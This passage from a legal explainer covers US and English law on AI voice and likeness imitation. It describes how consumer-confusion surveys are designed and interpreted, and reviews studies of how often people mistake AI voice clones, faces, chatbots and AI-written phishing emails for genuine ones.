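Swift would have a more direct claim under the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. This state-law right varies between states. The claimant generally has to show that someone used the identity for gain without consent, but doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived. An advertisement labelled "this is an AI imitation of Tom Waits" might avoid a claim for confusion and still infringe this right. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that California makes an exception for material used to create something entirely new, but that the Meta chatbots didn't seem to qualify because they simply used the stars' images.

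Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law similarly prohibit using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice in advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that these sections don't cover digital replicas of living people, because New York had added a separate section for replicas of the dead. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had held that a computer-generated image could be a "portrait". The invented names didn't protect Lovo either, because the statute lists a person's voice separately from the name. The law doesn't cover newsworthy uses, and claimants have only a year to sue, although Oetken thought that the stream of new clips might keep restarting that period.

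The newer digital-replica laws mostly fill gaps like the one Midler faced, when the voice in the commercial legally belonged to Hedwig. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects both a person's actual voice and a simulation of it. It also covers people who distribute software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised likenesses. California passed two laws in 2024. One requires the estate's consent for certain replicas of dead performers. The other makes some contract terms unenforceable if they let a replica replace a performer's own work without reasonably specific details of its use, unless a lawyer or union represented the performer. New York has a similar rule on contracts. These rules address what happened on Fiverr more directly than any test of confusion, though neither actor had agreed to a replica.

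The NO FAKES bill, which senators of both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would create a national right over realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. It would cover everyone, not only celebrities, and heirs could enforce the right for a period after death. Online platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas when the person gave notice, and companies could be liable for products designed mainly to make such replicas. The bill exempts news, commentary and parody, so Meta's labels would become part of a dispute about whether its characters were parodies. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

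A law that doesn't require confusion can still require that the person be recognizable. The bill would protect a replica only if people could readily identify it as a particular individual, and Tennessee's definition of a voice has a similar condition. Lehrman and Sage easily met New York's recognition requirement at the pleading stage, partly because Lovo had boasted that its copies were practically indistinguishable from the originals. They had insisted that the voices called Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman were direct copies, not blends of many speakers. An actor whose recordings went into a blend that nobody could identify would have to rely on a contract or on copyright in the recordings.

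## How do surveys measure confusion, and how much must be proved?

A judge may have to decide whether listeners would take a cloned voice for a particular actor, or whether a bank's customers would take a stranger's chatbot for the bank's own. The judge can rely on personal experience or on a survey of those people. Lawyers in American trademark cases often commission such surveys. An expert shows the disputed item to several hundred people, asks who they think is behind it, and reports how many give the wrong answer. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence that federal judges consult, explains the advantage of surveys over ordinary witnesses. A party is unlikely to call a witness who disagrees with it, whereas the other side can inspect how a survey expert found the respondents and what each one answered.

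### One item or two

Most American confusion surveys follow one of two designs, which take their names from lawsuits of the 1970s over light bulbs and lemonade.

Union Carbide made EVEREADY batteries and flashlights. In 1971 an unrelated company called Ever-Ready started selling lamps and miniature bulbs under its own name, and Union Carbide sued. Its expert surveyed about a thousand people on the lamps and another thousand on the bulbs. In the lamp survey, the interviewers did the following:

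1. They screened out people who worked in the lamp industry.
2. They showed a picture of an Ever-Ready lamp and asked who the respondent thought "puts out" the lamp.
3. They asked, "What makes you think so?"
4. They asked the respondent to name any other products "put out by the same concern".

Only 6 of the 1,009 respondents named Union Carbide, but 551 of them (55%) named batteries or other Union Carbide products in answer to the last question. The trial judge gave the surveys almost no weight. In 1976 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed that decision, because people can be confused about a company whose name they don't know, as in the Jif case.

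The other design comes from a dispute between Squirt, a grapefruit drink, and Quirst, a lemonade that Seven-Up brought out in 1978. McMillian (1980), in *Squirtco v. Seven-Up Company*, describes two surveys by Squirt's maker. In Chicago, where Quirst was not yet on sale, interviewers played women leaving a department store four radio advertisements, for Squirt, Quirst, a disinfectant and a cheese. They asked whether Squirt and Quirst were "put out by the same company or by different companies", and why the respondent thought so. In Phoenix, where shops stocked both drinks, they asked women who had bought soft drinks that day the same questions, without playing advertisements.

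| Answer | Chicago (152 people) | Phoenix (476 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 34% | 23% |
| Different companies | 55% | 34% |
| Don't know | 11% | 43% |

In a Squirt survey, the interviewer supplies both names and raises the idea of a connection, so respondents may see a link that would never have occurred to them in a shop. This design is fair if buyers see the two products side by side. In an Eveready survey, respondents have to remember the older brand without help, so the expert can miss confusion about a brand that people would recognise but can't readily recall. Isaacson and Botner, in *The Trademark Reporter*, describe a debate about whether the Eveready design works only for well-known marks.

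Impersonators usually pick names that people know, so this weakness will seldom matter for them. Someone with a blocked card also sees only one chat window, so the Eveready design suits a fake support agent. The Squirt design would suit a page of search results that lists the bank's own help page next to the imitator's.

The Eveready questions need some changes for an invented newspaper article. About 59% of the people in the bulb survey correctly said that Ever-Ready put out the bulbs, because the pack said so. If an interviewer showed people Command's false article and asked who put it out, most would probably read The Guardian's name off the screen. Their answer would be wrong, but it wouldn't show whether they believed the label or were repeating it. The expert would have to ask who they think wrote the text, without suggesting a journalist or a machine.

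Seven-Up tried to avoid asking about opinions. Its researchers stopped 175 shoppers in Phoenix who had used coupons for soft drinks and asked them to say, without looking, which brand they had bought. Of the 70 who said Squirt, three had Quirst. The trial judge counted this as 4.3%, but Seven-Up preferred to divide by all 175 shoppers, which gave 1.7%. Both figures are far below the 23% who told interviewers in the same city that one company made both drinks, because many people who are wrong about who makes a drink still pick up the right bottle.

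### Whom to ask, and what

A survey is useful only if the respondents are the people whose beliefs matter in the case. Diamond and her co-authors note that spectators and runners at races know more about running shoe designs than the average buyer, so a survey of them exaggerates how well the public recognises a design. In another case, the judge criticised a survey about the restaurant chain Hooters for including no women, although women were nearly a third of the chain's customers.

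For a chatbot that poses as a bank, the right people to survey are the bank's customers who might look online for help with a card. A survey of adults in general would understate the confusion, because most of them would have no reason to think of that bank. The choice is harder for the newspapers suing Cohere. Cohere would argue for surveying the businesses that buy its software, while the newspapers would argue for surveying people who want to read the news.

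Ideally, the expert would choose respondents at random from everyone in the relevant group. In practice, nearly all surveys for trademark cases use paid members of commercial online survey panels. According to Diamond and colleagues, such a sample is generally adequate for comparing two groups who see different things, but less reliable for estimating a precise share of the public. Experts also have to screen out bots and careless respondents. One judge doubted a survey partly because the expert seemed not to have read the written answers, which included "cool" and "LOL".

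The wording of a survey question can suggest an answer. People tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests, and in several studies this inflated the number of "yes" answers by about 10%. "Is this chat run by Aldermoor Bank?" is therefore a bad question. Even "Which company runs this chat?" implies that a company does. "Who, if anyone, do you think runs this chat?" is better.

Survey respondents also guess, and some will say they have heard of a security company that does not exist. Offering an explicit "don't know" option commonly raises the proportion who give that answer by 20% to 25%, though it may also let people with a real opinion avoid the effort of stating it. In the Squirt case, Seven-Up objected that a choice between "same" and "different" made "I don't know" sound like an improper answer, but 43% of the Phoenix respondents gave that answer.

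The order of questions also matters. Cummings (1983), in *Henri's Food Products Company, Inc. v. Kraft, Inc*, describes a survey from a dispute between Kraft, which made Miracle Whip, and Henri's, which made a yogurt-based rival salad dressing called Yogowhip. The survey's own designer admitted that it was biased. Henri's wanted to see how bad the evidence could get while its lawyers planned their strategy. Before showing anyone the jar, interviewers asked three times what the word "whip" brought to mind, and by the third time 38% said Miracle Whip. Even so, only 11% then named Kraft or Miracle Whip as the maker of Yogowhip. In a second survey without these questions, the figure was 7.6%.

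### The control

Some respondents will name a famous brand whatever the expert shows them. To measure this, the expert randomly assigns respondents to see either the disputed item or a control, which is the same item without the disputed feature. Both groups answer the same questions, so guessing, leading wording and existing beliefs should affect both equally. Net confusion is the share of people confused by the disputed item minus the share confused by the control.

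Subtracting the control group's confusion rate can greatly reduce the result. In a 2009 case between two makers of protein drinks, 51.9% of the people who saw the disputed product were confused, but so were 26.5% of those who saw the control, which left net confusion of 25.4%. Neither the Eveready surveys nor the Squirt surveys had a control group. In Eveready, for example, nobody knows how many people would also have said "batteries" after seeing a bulb with a different name.

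A control should differ from the disputed item only in the feature at issue, but the two sides' experts will want different controls. If the control for a fake bank chat were a chat about gardening, hardly anyone would name the bank, and net confusion would look too high. If the control also sounded like the bank, many people in both groups would name the bank, and net confusion would look too low. When an expert reports a surprisingly high or low figure, the control is the first thing to check.

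### A worked example

Suppose Aldermoor, the fictional bank, sues the company whose support agent chats with Aldermoor's customers as though it were the bank. Aldermoor's expert recruits 400 people who hold an Aldermoor card and have looked online for help with a bank card. Half read the disputed chat, and the other half read a control with the same layout, price, tone and opening message from the customer about her Aldermoor card. In the control, the agent gives general advice and never speaks as though it can see the account or repair the card. Both groups then say who, if anyone, they think runs the chat, and why.

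Of the 200 people who read the disputed chat, 46 (23%) think the bank runs it. Of the 200 who read the control, 14 (7%) think so, perhaps because the customer's message mentions Aldermoor or because they bank there. Net confusion is 23 − 7 = 16 percentage points.

A different 400 people would have given a slightly different result. The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error, which for a difference between two groups is

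√(0.23 × 0.77 / 200 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives 16 ± 6.8, or roughly 9 to 23 points. If the expert repeated the survey many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. Four times as many respondents would halve the margin, giving an interval of about 13 to 19 points.

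The interval covers only chance variation from sampling. It doesn't account for errors such as recruiting the wrong people, or for the fact that someone reading a transcript is calmer than a customer whose card has just failed in a shop. The calculation also assumes that the expert chose respondents at random, which isn't true of a paid panel. Many statisticians accept it as an approximation if the panel resembles the relevant group in the ways that affect the answers.

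### How sure are the respondents?

The survey counts all 46 people equally, although some may be certain that they are dealing with Aldermoor and others may have just picked the most likely name. Beebe, Germano and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law*, argue that this is a basic fault in the standard designs. Using facts from recent lawsuits, they ran each survey in two forms, one with the usual answers and one that also let respondents show how confident they were, for example on a seven-point scale. They report that the second form revealed a great deal of uncertainty that the first had hidden. By their account, the first surveys in trademark cases, about a century ago, recorded how strongly people held their beliefs, but later experts dropped the practice.

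Beebe and colleagues conclude that a survey showing only weakly held beliefs, or one that doesn't test their strength, shouldn't be enough on its own to prove a plaintiff's case. They reason that people are less likely to act on a weak belief, and that the context of a real purchase may correct it. They also suggest that a judge who finds weak confusion could order a disclaimer instead of banning the product.

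Suppose 16 of Aldermoor's 46 confused respondents are sure that the bank runs the chat, and the other 30 think it only slightly more likely than not. Suppose also that 2 of the 14 confused respondents in the control group are sure. Counting only people who are sure, net confusion falls from 16 points to 7 (8% − 1%). The difference could be decisive in English law, where only customers who assume a connection count towards passing off. A confidence scale would identify them directly, whereas English judges now have to rely on emails and forum posts.

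Requiring respondents to be highly confident in every case would be a mistake, because how sure people need to be before they act depends on what is at stake. A person may need to be nearly certain before buying a piano, but someone stuck at a supermarket till may type in a date of birth on a hunch. In a survey about a fake bank, counting how many respondents start to enter their details would be more informative than asking how sure they feel.

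### How many people are enough?

American judges have never agreed on a percentage for the "appreciable number" of confused buyers that Cohere said the publishers must show, but they compare each new survey with older ones. Cummings did this in the Yogowhip case, where he had to decide what to make of 7.6%. Kraft could not point to any case in which so low a figure had shown likely confusion, and he held that it weighed against infringement. The cases that he and other appeal judges compared include these:

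| Dispute | Share confused | How the court treated it |
|---|---|---|
| K-Mart and The Mart, 1979 | 7.2% | Unconvincing |
| Miracle Whip and Yogowhip, 1983 | 7.6% | Weighed against infringement |
| Steinway and Grotrian-Steinweg pianos, 1973 | 8.5% | Strong evidence of confusion |
| Love's and Wuv's restaurants, 1980 | 9% | "Questionable"; no infringement |
| Beefeater gin and a Beefeater restaurant, 1978 | 10% | Gave it credit |
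| Jockey and Burkard, 1975 | 11.4% | Some support for confusion |
| Humble Oil and American Oil, 1966 | 18% | Some support for confusion |
| Squirt and Quirst, 1980 | About 25% | Enough to support confusion |
| Eveready and Ever-Ready, 1976 | About 55% | Far more than enough |

A survey confusion rate below 10% tends to hurt the plaintiff, one between 10% and 20% helps if the other evidence is good, and one of 25% or more is solid support. These bands are only a rough guide to what a judge will do, since 8.5% was strong evidence for Steinway while 9% did little to help Love's.

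One reason is that the percentages don't measure the same thing. Most of the older ones are raw figures with nothing subtracted for guessing. In the K-Mart survey, for example, 5.7% of respondents also thought The Mart had the same owners as Kings, a different department store, so the net figure was only about 1.5%. Squirt surveys also tend to produce more confusion than Eveready surveys of the same products, because the interviewer names both brands.

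Judges also disagree about which answers to count. In the Squirt case, interviewers asked people for their reasons. The trial judge counted 61 Phoenix respondents who said "same company" for a reason that showed confusion. He then added 53 who said "different companies" but whose reasons also seemed confused to him. He put the total, 114 out of 476, at about 25%, though it is nearer 24%. Seven-Up called this irrational, but the appeals court let the finding stand because it was not clearly wrong, while admitting that it might well have decided the case differently.

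A survey is only one piece of evidence, and a judge weighs it with the other Polaroid or Sleekcraft factors. In the Squirt case, the judge relied partly on the fact that soft drinks are cheap and people buy them without much thought.

Aldermoor's 16 points would therefore probably count in its favour without settling the case. A judge would also consider that the agent talks like the bank and deals with the bank's own customers, and together this evidence should be enough. The seriousness of the mistake should matter too, although the usual lists of factors don't mention it directly. A 16% confusion rate does little harm when shoppers buy the wrong lemonade, but it is alarming when a bank's customers give their personal details to a stranger.

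### The share confused and the standard of proof

A claim can succeed even if most people in the survey were not confused. Defendants who argue otherwise mix up the share of people confused with how sure the court must be. The court must be more than 50% sure that the share is large enough, but the share itself can be far below half. For example, a judge who is 60% sure that 15% of customers are confused can find for the bank, while a judge who is 99% sure that 3% are confused can find against it.

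Aldermoor's survey can provide rough numbers for this, assuming that it is the only evidence, that its only fault is chance variation, and that the judge had no earlier opinion about the true figure.

| If the judge thinks an appreciable number is at least | Chance that the true net share is that high |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 96% |
| 15% | About 61% |
| 20% | About 13% |

A judge who thinks 15% confusion is enough should find for the bank, even though the lower end of the 95% interval is 9 points. Scientists use 95% by convention, and civil courts don't require it. A defendant's expert who tells the judge to rely only on the lower end of the interval is asking for a much stricter standard of proof. A judge who requires at least 20% should find against the bank, despite being almost certain that some of its customers are confused.

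A 61% probability leaves little room for other doubts. If the judge suspects the control differed slightly too much from the disputed chat, the probability could easily fall below 50%. A larger survey would help only if the true level of confusion were clearly above 15%.

### When judges let surveys in

Sixty years ago American judges were unsure whether they could accept surveys, partly because lawyers could not cross-examine the respondents in court. Federal rules now allow experts to rely on the kind of data that others in their field reasonably use, and judges usually give a flawed survey less weight rather than exclude it. They still exclude some surveys, for example when the respondents came from the wrong group or when an expert claims that a label caused a belief but used no control group. Lawyers may help decide what the questions should cover, but they should have no contact with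 the respondents and no part in the analysis. Some judges remain sceptical. Richard Posner, a longtime Seventh Circuit judge, wrote of the "tricks of the survey researcher's black arts", as Beebe and his co-authors recall.

English judges are much more reluctant to rely on surveys. In Imperial v Philip Morris, a case from the early 1980s, the maker of John Player Special cigarettes sued over a rival brand that, like its own, came in black packs. Mr Justice Whitford found fault with the surveys and set out conditions that English courts still use. A survey must question enough people, and they must fairly represent the relevant public. The questions must not lead people or push them into speculating about things they would never otherwise have considered. A party that relies on a survey must disclose how many surveys it carried out, its instructions to interviewers, and everyone's exact answers.

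The rule about disclosing every survey addresses a problem seen in the Yogowhip case. Kraft commissioned its own survey but never put it in evidence, relying instead on the biased one that Henri's had run. An English judge would have expected to see both surveys.

In 2012, the Court of Appeal limited the use of surveys in Interflora v Marks and Spencer. Marks and Spencer had paid Google to show its flower advertisements to people who searched for "interflora". Interflora, a network of florists, wanted to use surveys to find members of the public who would testify about what they thought the advertisements meant. Lord Justice Lewison refused. He reasoned that the average consumer is a legal standard, which a judge can usually apply to ordinary goods and services without hearing from a selection of shoppers. A party now needs the court's permission to rely on a survey, and must show that the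 evidence would be of real value and worth its cost. It may first pay for a pilot survey, at its own risk, to support the request. Courts are more likely to allow a survey if the market is specialised and unfamiliar to judges, or if the question is whether the public recognises a mark at all.

Lewison's reasoning is persuasive for flowers and groceries, but less so for AI output. A judge who already knows that an article is invented can't easily imagine reading it without that knowledge. In Getty's case, a survey using a picture without the watermark as the control could have shown how many users thought Getty had licensed its collection and how many thought Stability had taken it without a licence. The survey would have needed care, because by the 2025 trial people knew far more about image generators than users had in 2022.

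Aldermoor would have a stronger argument for permission to use survey evidence if it sued for passing off. That claim depends on whether a substantial number of its customers are deceived, which is closer to a question of fact about real people than the average consumer test is.

### What each stage requires

A claimant doesn't need the same evidence throughout a lawsuit.

| Stage | United States | England |
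|---|---|---|
| Attempt to end the case early | The facts alleged, if true, must make the claim plausible | The claim must have a real prospect of success |
| Temporary injunction before trial | The claimant must be likely to win and likely to suffer harm that money can't repair; the judge also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest | There must be a serious question to be tried; the judge then considers whether money would be enough and which side an order would hurt more |
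| Trial | More likely than not | More likely than not |

Plaintiffs do not need a survey at the first stage of a case, so McMahon let the publishers' claims go forward without one. But a survey can still help. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the western states accepted one as enough to support the allegation of a misleading message in a complaint against Starbucks.

A temporary injunction often matters most to the victim of an impersonation, because a fake support agent may do its damage in days. To get one, an American claimant must show that it will probably win, so a quick survey can be valuable. Since 2020, federal law has presumed that a trademark owner who makes this showing will suffer irreparable harm, unless the defendant proves otherwise. Judges tolerate some shortcuts in a quick survey, but Diamond and colleagues insist that the expert must still train interviewers properly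 and disclose all methods. An English claimant needs to show only that there is a serious question to be tried, so transcripts of the chats should usually be enough.

In American courts, a reliable survey can prevent the other side from winning summary judgment before trial by showing a real dispute about confusion. At trial, several American courts have inferred that a wealthy plaintiff without a survey didn't commission one because the results would have been unfavourable. An English judge would be unlikely to draw that inference, because the judge would probably have discouraged the survey.

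None of the main rulings so far on an AI system's output has rested on a consumer survey. Most of the American rulings came too early in the case for surveys, and Smith relied on other evidence in the Getty case. Surveys could play a part when the Cohere litigation reaches summary judgment. The publishers would want to show ordinary readers the invented Guardian article as it appeared on the screen, with the same text without a newspaper's name as the control. Cohere would want to survey people who use its software at work, including a group who had read a warning that the model invents sources.

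## How often are people taken in by AI imitations?

Psychologists and computer scientists have run tests much like trademark surveys. They play people a voice or show them a face, ask a question and count the wrong answers. But the question is usually whether the voice or face is real or AI-generated, while a court deciding an impersonation claim needs to know whom people think they are dealing with.

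### How to read an error rate

Suppose the chief executive of Aldermoor Bank has voiced its radio advertisements for years, and a fraudster starts phoning customers with a clone of her voice. A researcher plays 300 customers one of the advertisements and then a second clip, and asks whether the same person is speaking in both. The second clip has three versions, each played to 100 customers.

| Second clip | Customers who say "same person" |
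|---|---|
| Another genuine recording | 90 of 100 |
| The clone | 80 of 100 |
| A stranger with a similar voice | 30 of 100 |

The hit rate is the share of customers who say "same" when the voice really is the chief executive's, here 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share who say "same" when it isn't, which is 80% for the clone and 30% for the stranger. Since 30% were ready to say "same" about anyone who sounded roughly right, the clone itself accounts for only 50 of its 80 points, and that is the figure to compare with net confusion in a survey. One customer in ten doubts even the genuine recording, so a perfect clone would have scored about 90%.

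Now suppose the researcher warns a fresh set of customers about voice fraud, and they become more suspicious of every voice. This time 70 accept the genuine recording, 60 accept the clone and 10 accept the stranger. The clone deceives fewer people than before, but its acceptance rate is still 50 points higher than the stranger's, and the customers are no better at telling voices apart. Psychologists use the term "response bias" for a general tendency to favour one answer. They measure it separately from sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), which is zero when people are equally likely to accept genuine and fake items.

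Both figures matter to the bank. The 50 points show how much of the mistake comes from the clone, and the raw 80% or 60% shows how many customers might do what the voice tells them.

### Is this the same person?

In the experiments closest to the legal question, listeners judge who is speaking. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played pairs of short clips to 304 people and asked whether both clips came from the same person. The listeners didn't know that some of the voices were clones. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, collected about 125,000 such answers from 1,290 listeners, using the voices of 100 public figures. The table gives the share of "same person" answers, for the median listener in the first experiment and for all listeners combined in the second.

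| What listeners heard | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two genuine recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A genuine recording and a clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| Genuine recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Barrington and colleagues summarise their result as about 80%, but that is before subtracting the 11% for different people. Net confusion is about 72 points. This figure is rough because it uses medians, but it is still very high by the standards of trademark surveys. The same subtraction on Tang and Groh's figures leaves 33 points.

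Much of the difference probably comes from the recordings. Barrington's speakers made all their clips for one project, while Tang and Groh took theirs from interviews and podcasts, and the same person can sound quite different on two occasions. Tang and Groh emphasise that their listeners heard a clone and its source as different people in 41% of answers, but the listeners said the same of 31% of the genuine pairs, so the 41% offers limited reassurance. The pairs of different people in their test were also hard to tell apart, because they shared a gender, an age group and a regional or ethnic background.

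Clones vary widely around these averages. For about a quarter of Tang and Groh's 400 clone pairs, most listeners said the voices belonged to different people. A court would therefore need a test of the particular clone in dispute.

Both experiments put two items side by side, like the Squirt survey. A telephone call is more like the Eveready survey, because the victim can compare the voice only with a memory. The caller usually also gives a name, as in "Hi Grandma, it's Tom," which probably makes a mediocre clone far more convincing. Neither experiment included such an introduction.

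People match voices more accurately when they know the speaker, so familiarity should help the victim. Tang and Groh asked listeners to pick the first speaker's name from a list of four, and in 78% of trials they chose a wrong name or said they didn't know. Those listeners didn't know the voice, so they are the wrong people to ask in a case like Tom Waits's.

### Is this a real voice or face?

Many more experiments ask people to sort genuine items from AI-generated ones. Barrington and colleagues gave this task to a separate group of 300 listeners. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested three groups of 50 people in Britain. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 adults aged 18 to 30 on both voices and faces. The genuine items are the control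 in all three.

| Study | AI-generated items | AI items called real | Genuine items called real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test | Invented voices | 41% | 81% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test | Cloned voices | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, repeat | Cloned voices | 70% | 72% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Cloned voices | 49% | 56% |
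| Ivory and colleagues | Invented faces | 43% | 74% |

If people can't tell the difference at all, the last two columns match, as they very nearly do for the clones that Lavan and colleagues tested. Listeners were much better at telling the difference when the voices were invented rather than copied from a particular person.

The share of real voices that listeners judge to be human, which serves as the control, can change with the other voices in the test. Lavan and colleagues used the same forty recordings of real people in their first two tests. Listeners called 81% of them human when the other voices were invented by AI, but only 62% when the others were clones of real people, perhaps because good clones made them doubt every voice. An expert designing a court survey about cloned voices should expect the same effect and show each respondent only one item.

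None of these results shows that anyone mistook a clone for a particular person, so they would not help an actor like Paul Lehrman prove false endorsement. Invented faces are even less relevant to the legal question because they belong to nobody. A fraudster can put one on a fake employee's profile, but impersonates the company by putting its name beside the face.

People may be even worse at spotting AI faces than the table suggests. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* compared ordinary participants with super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering faces. The ordinary participants flagged only 30% or 31% of the AI faces as synthetic, and so took roughly 70% for real people. They did worse than chance because they were more likely to call a genuine face synthetic than an AI one. Super-recognisers flagged 41% of the AI faces,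 but did no better than chance after adjusting for the genuine faces they wrongly flagged. Ivory's participants took far fewer AI faces for real, probably in part because they judged different pictures.

The evidence on video is older and mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people did only slightly better than chance at telling real from fake videos of someone talking, and a large one in which people told fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80% of the time. Most viewers know well how a leading politician looks and talks, but customers don't know their bank's finance director that well. Video generators have also improved greatly since those tests, so the old error rates are best read as a minimum.

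### Chatbots that pass for people

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had 284 students and online volunteers play a game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Each participant exchanged text messages with a human and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular sort of person, participants picked it over the real human in 73% of games. Without that instruction, they picked it in 36%. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s included as a control, in 23%.

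A score of 50% would mean that people couldn't tell the difference, so at 73% the model seemed more human than the human did. That doesn't mean 73% of a bank's customers would take a chatbot for a person, because customers don't choose between two partners, one of whom must be human. ELIZA scored 23%, though probably far fewer people would take it for a person, so some of GPT-4.5's wins must also come from careless or unlucky guesses. But developers have released several generations of stronger models since that experiment.

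Speech has been harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogues, human judges mistook about 16% of the conversations between a person and a machine for conversations between people. They also mistook about 30% of the conversations between people for conversations with a machine, so some of their success in detecting machines came from a tendency to suspect them.

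Both tests measure whether people notice a machine, not whether they know who operates it. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that tested whether software can pass for a particular person, which is much closer to impersonation. Twenty friends and colleagues of one of the researchers each chatted by text with the real researcher and an AI imitation at the same time, on a set topic, and then chose between them. They chose the real researcher in 13 rounds and the imitation in 7. In ten further rounds, the AI competed with a friend who was imitating the researcher, and the AI won seven.

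Seven out of 20 is 35%, but with so few rounds the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. Both results could easily be due to chance. The rules also forbade personal questions that only the real person could answer, which a suspicious friend would try first. That makes the imitation look better than it would in ordinary life, but the friends also had an advantage because they knew one of the two was a fake.

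### Emails in someone else's name

Studies of fake emails usually measure how many people click a link. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 54% for personalised emails written by AI, 54% for emails written by human experts, 56% for emails written by AI with human help, and 12% for the control group. Each group had only about 25 people.

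A field experiment on 7,741 email users at a university produced much lower figures. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent each user one of four kinds of email.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Personalised, written by hand | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Same for everyone, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
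| Same for everyone, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |

The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by emails sent, not emails delivered. With either denominator, AI-written emails with personal details were about two and a half times as effective as general ones. General emails were almost equally effective whether a human or a machine wrote them.

The two experiments differ partly because the university sent everyone training material a week before the emails started and told them to delete anything suspicious. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, suggests that people without this preparation would click more often, especially if the emails came from a more powerful model. Some recipients were also probably on holiday or had abandoned their accounts. A confusion survey would leave them out, because emails they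 never saw could not have misled them.

Click rates are an imperfect measure of belief, because some people may click out of curiosity and others may believe that the IT department sent the message but be too busy to deal with it. Czybik and colleagues invited everyone who clicked to answer some questions, but only 19 people finished the questionnaire, which is too few to estimate anything. Most of them found the AI-written emails highly plausible. The general emails don't work as a trademark control because they also had a false sender. Subtracting their click rate from that of the personalized emails measures the effect of the personal details. To measure the effect of the false identity, the researchers would have had to send the same request openly in an outsider's name.

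### Copied websites

There is little evidence about how many visitors believe copied websites. In the first year of its rule against impersonating businesses and government, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, shut down thirteen websites that posed as the FTC, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Highlights its Work Enforcing the (Relatively New) Impersonation Rule*. That count doesn't show how many people they deceived. In the university experiment, anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise, so the researchers didn't learn how many would have gone on to enter a password.

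An experiment on copied sites should compare the copy with a page that asks for the same details without the imitated company's name and design. That page would show how many people would give their details to any site. Comparing the copy with the real page could show no difference even if the copy fooled everyone. For example, if a copy of Aldermoor's login page is identical apart from the address, visitors who don't look at the address will trust both pages equally. The experiment should also record how many people check the address, since it is the only clue that the page is a copy.

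### Volunteers and customers

Most of the volunteers in these experiments knew to look for fakes. Ivory and colleagues point out that people normally assume what they see and hear is genuine until something makes them suspicious, and that telling volunteers some items are synthetic should make them suspicious. Their volunteers still leaned towards "real" for both faces and voices, so customers who have had no warning probably lean further. Volunteers also give the voice their full attention, as Barrington and colleagues note, while someone who answers the phone while cooking dinner does not. In January 2024, by one estimate, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Those voters had no warning, but the calls didn't produce an error rate.

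Tests that make listeners choose between "real" and "clone" can exaggerate how often people are deceived. If 60 out of 100 listeners have no idea whether a voice is a clone but must choose an answer, about 30 of them will say it is real. The researcher counts those 30 as deceived, though on a real call some of them would have hung up and rung the bank. Ivory's volunteers judged 49% of the cloned voices to be real, about the rate expected from guessing. A "don't know" option would separate the people who believed the voice from those who were guessing.

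*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 volunteers could tell human voices from AI voices in the openings of 16 scam calls, half read by people and half by software. They were right only 37.5% of the time, but this score is weak evidence of how often people are taken in by AI imitations. Most listeners took six of the eight AI voices for human and five of the eight human voices for AI. Only two people recorded the human clips, so the score may reflect how those two sounded. More importantly, every call was a fraud about a bank account, a tax bill, a lottery or a prize, so a listener could correctly label a voice human and still believe the story and pay.

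Guessing doesn't explain all the mistakes. Ivory's volunteers also rated their confidence from one to five, and for voices they averaged 3.83 when they were right and 3.74 when they were wrong. Discounting unsure answers, as Beebe and colleagues propose for trademark surveys, would therefore do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Customers have an advantage over most of these volunteers because they can talk back. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57% for clips of people reading a script and 77% for unscripted speech, though the unscripted clips also tended to be longer. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep the conversation going. That is sensible advice, but Jones and Bergen's participants could ask whatever they liked for several minutes, and most still mistook the machine for the human.

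### Reported losses

In June 2026 the FTC announced that Americans had reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, up from $2.95 billion in 2024. Nearly one in three fraud reports concerned an imposter. Reported losses to criminals posing as businesses, most of all banks, rose from $866 million to nearly $1 billion, and losses to those posing as government agencies rose from $789 million to about $920 million. The rest went to other imposters, such as people pretending to be a relative or a romantic partner.

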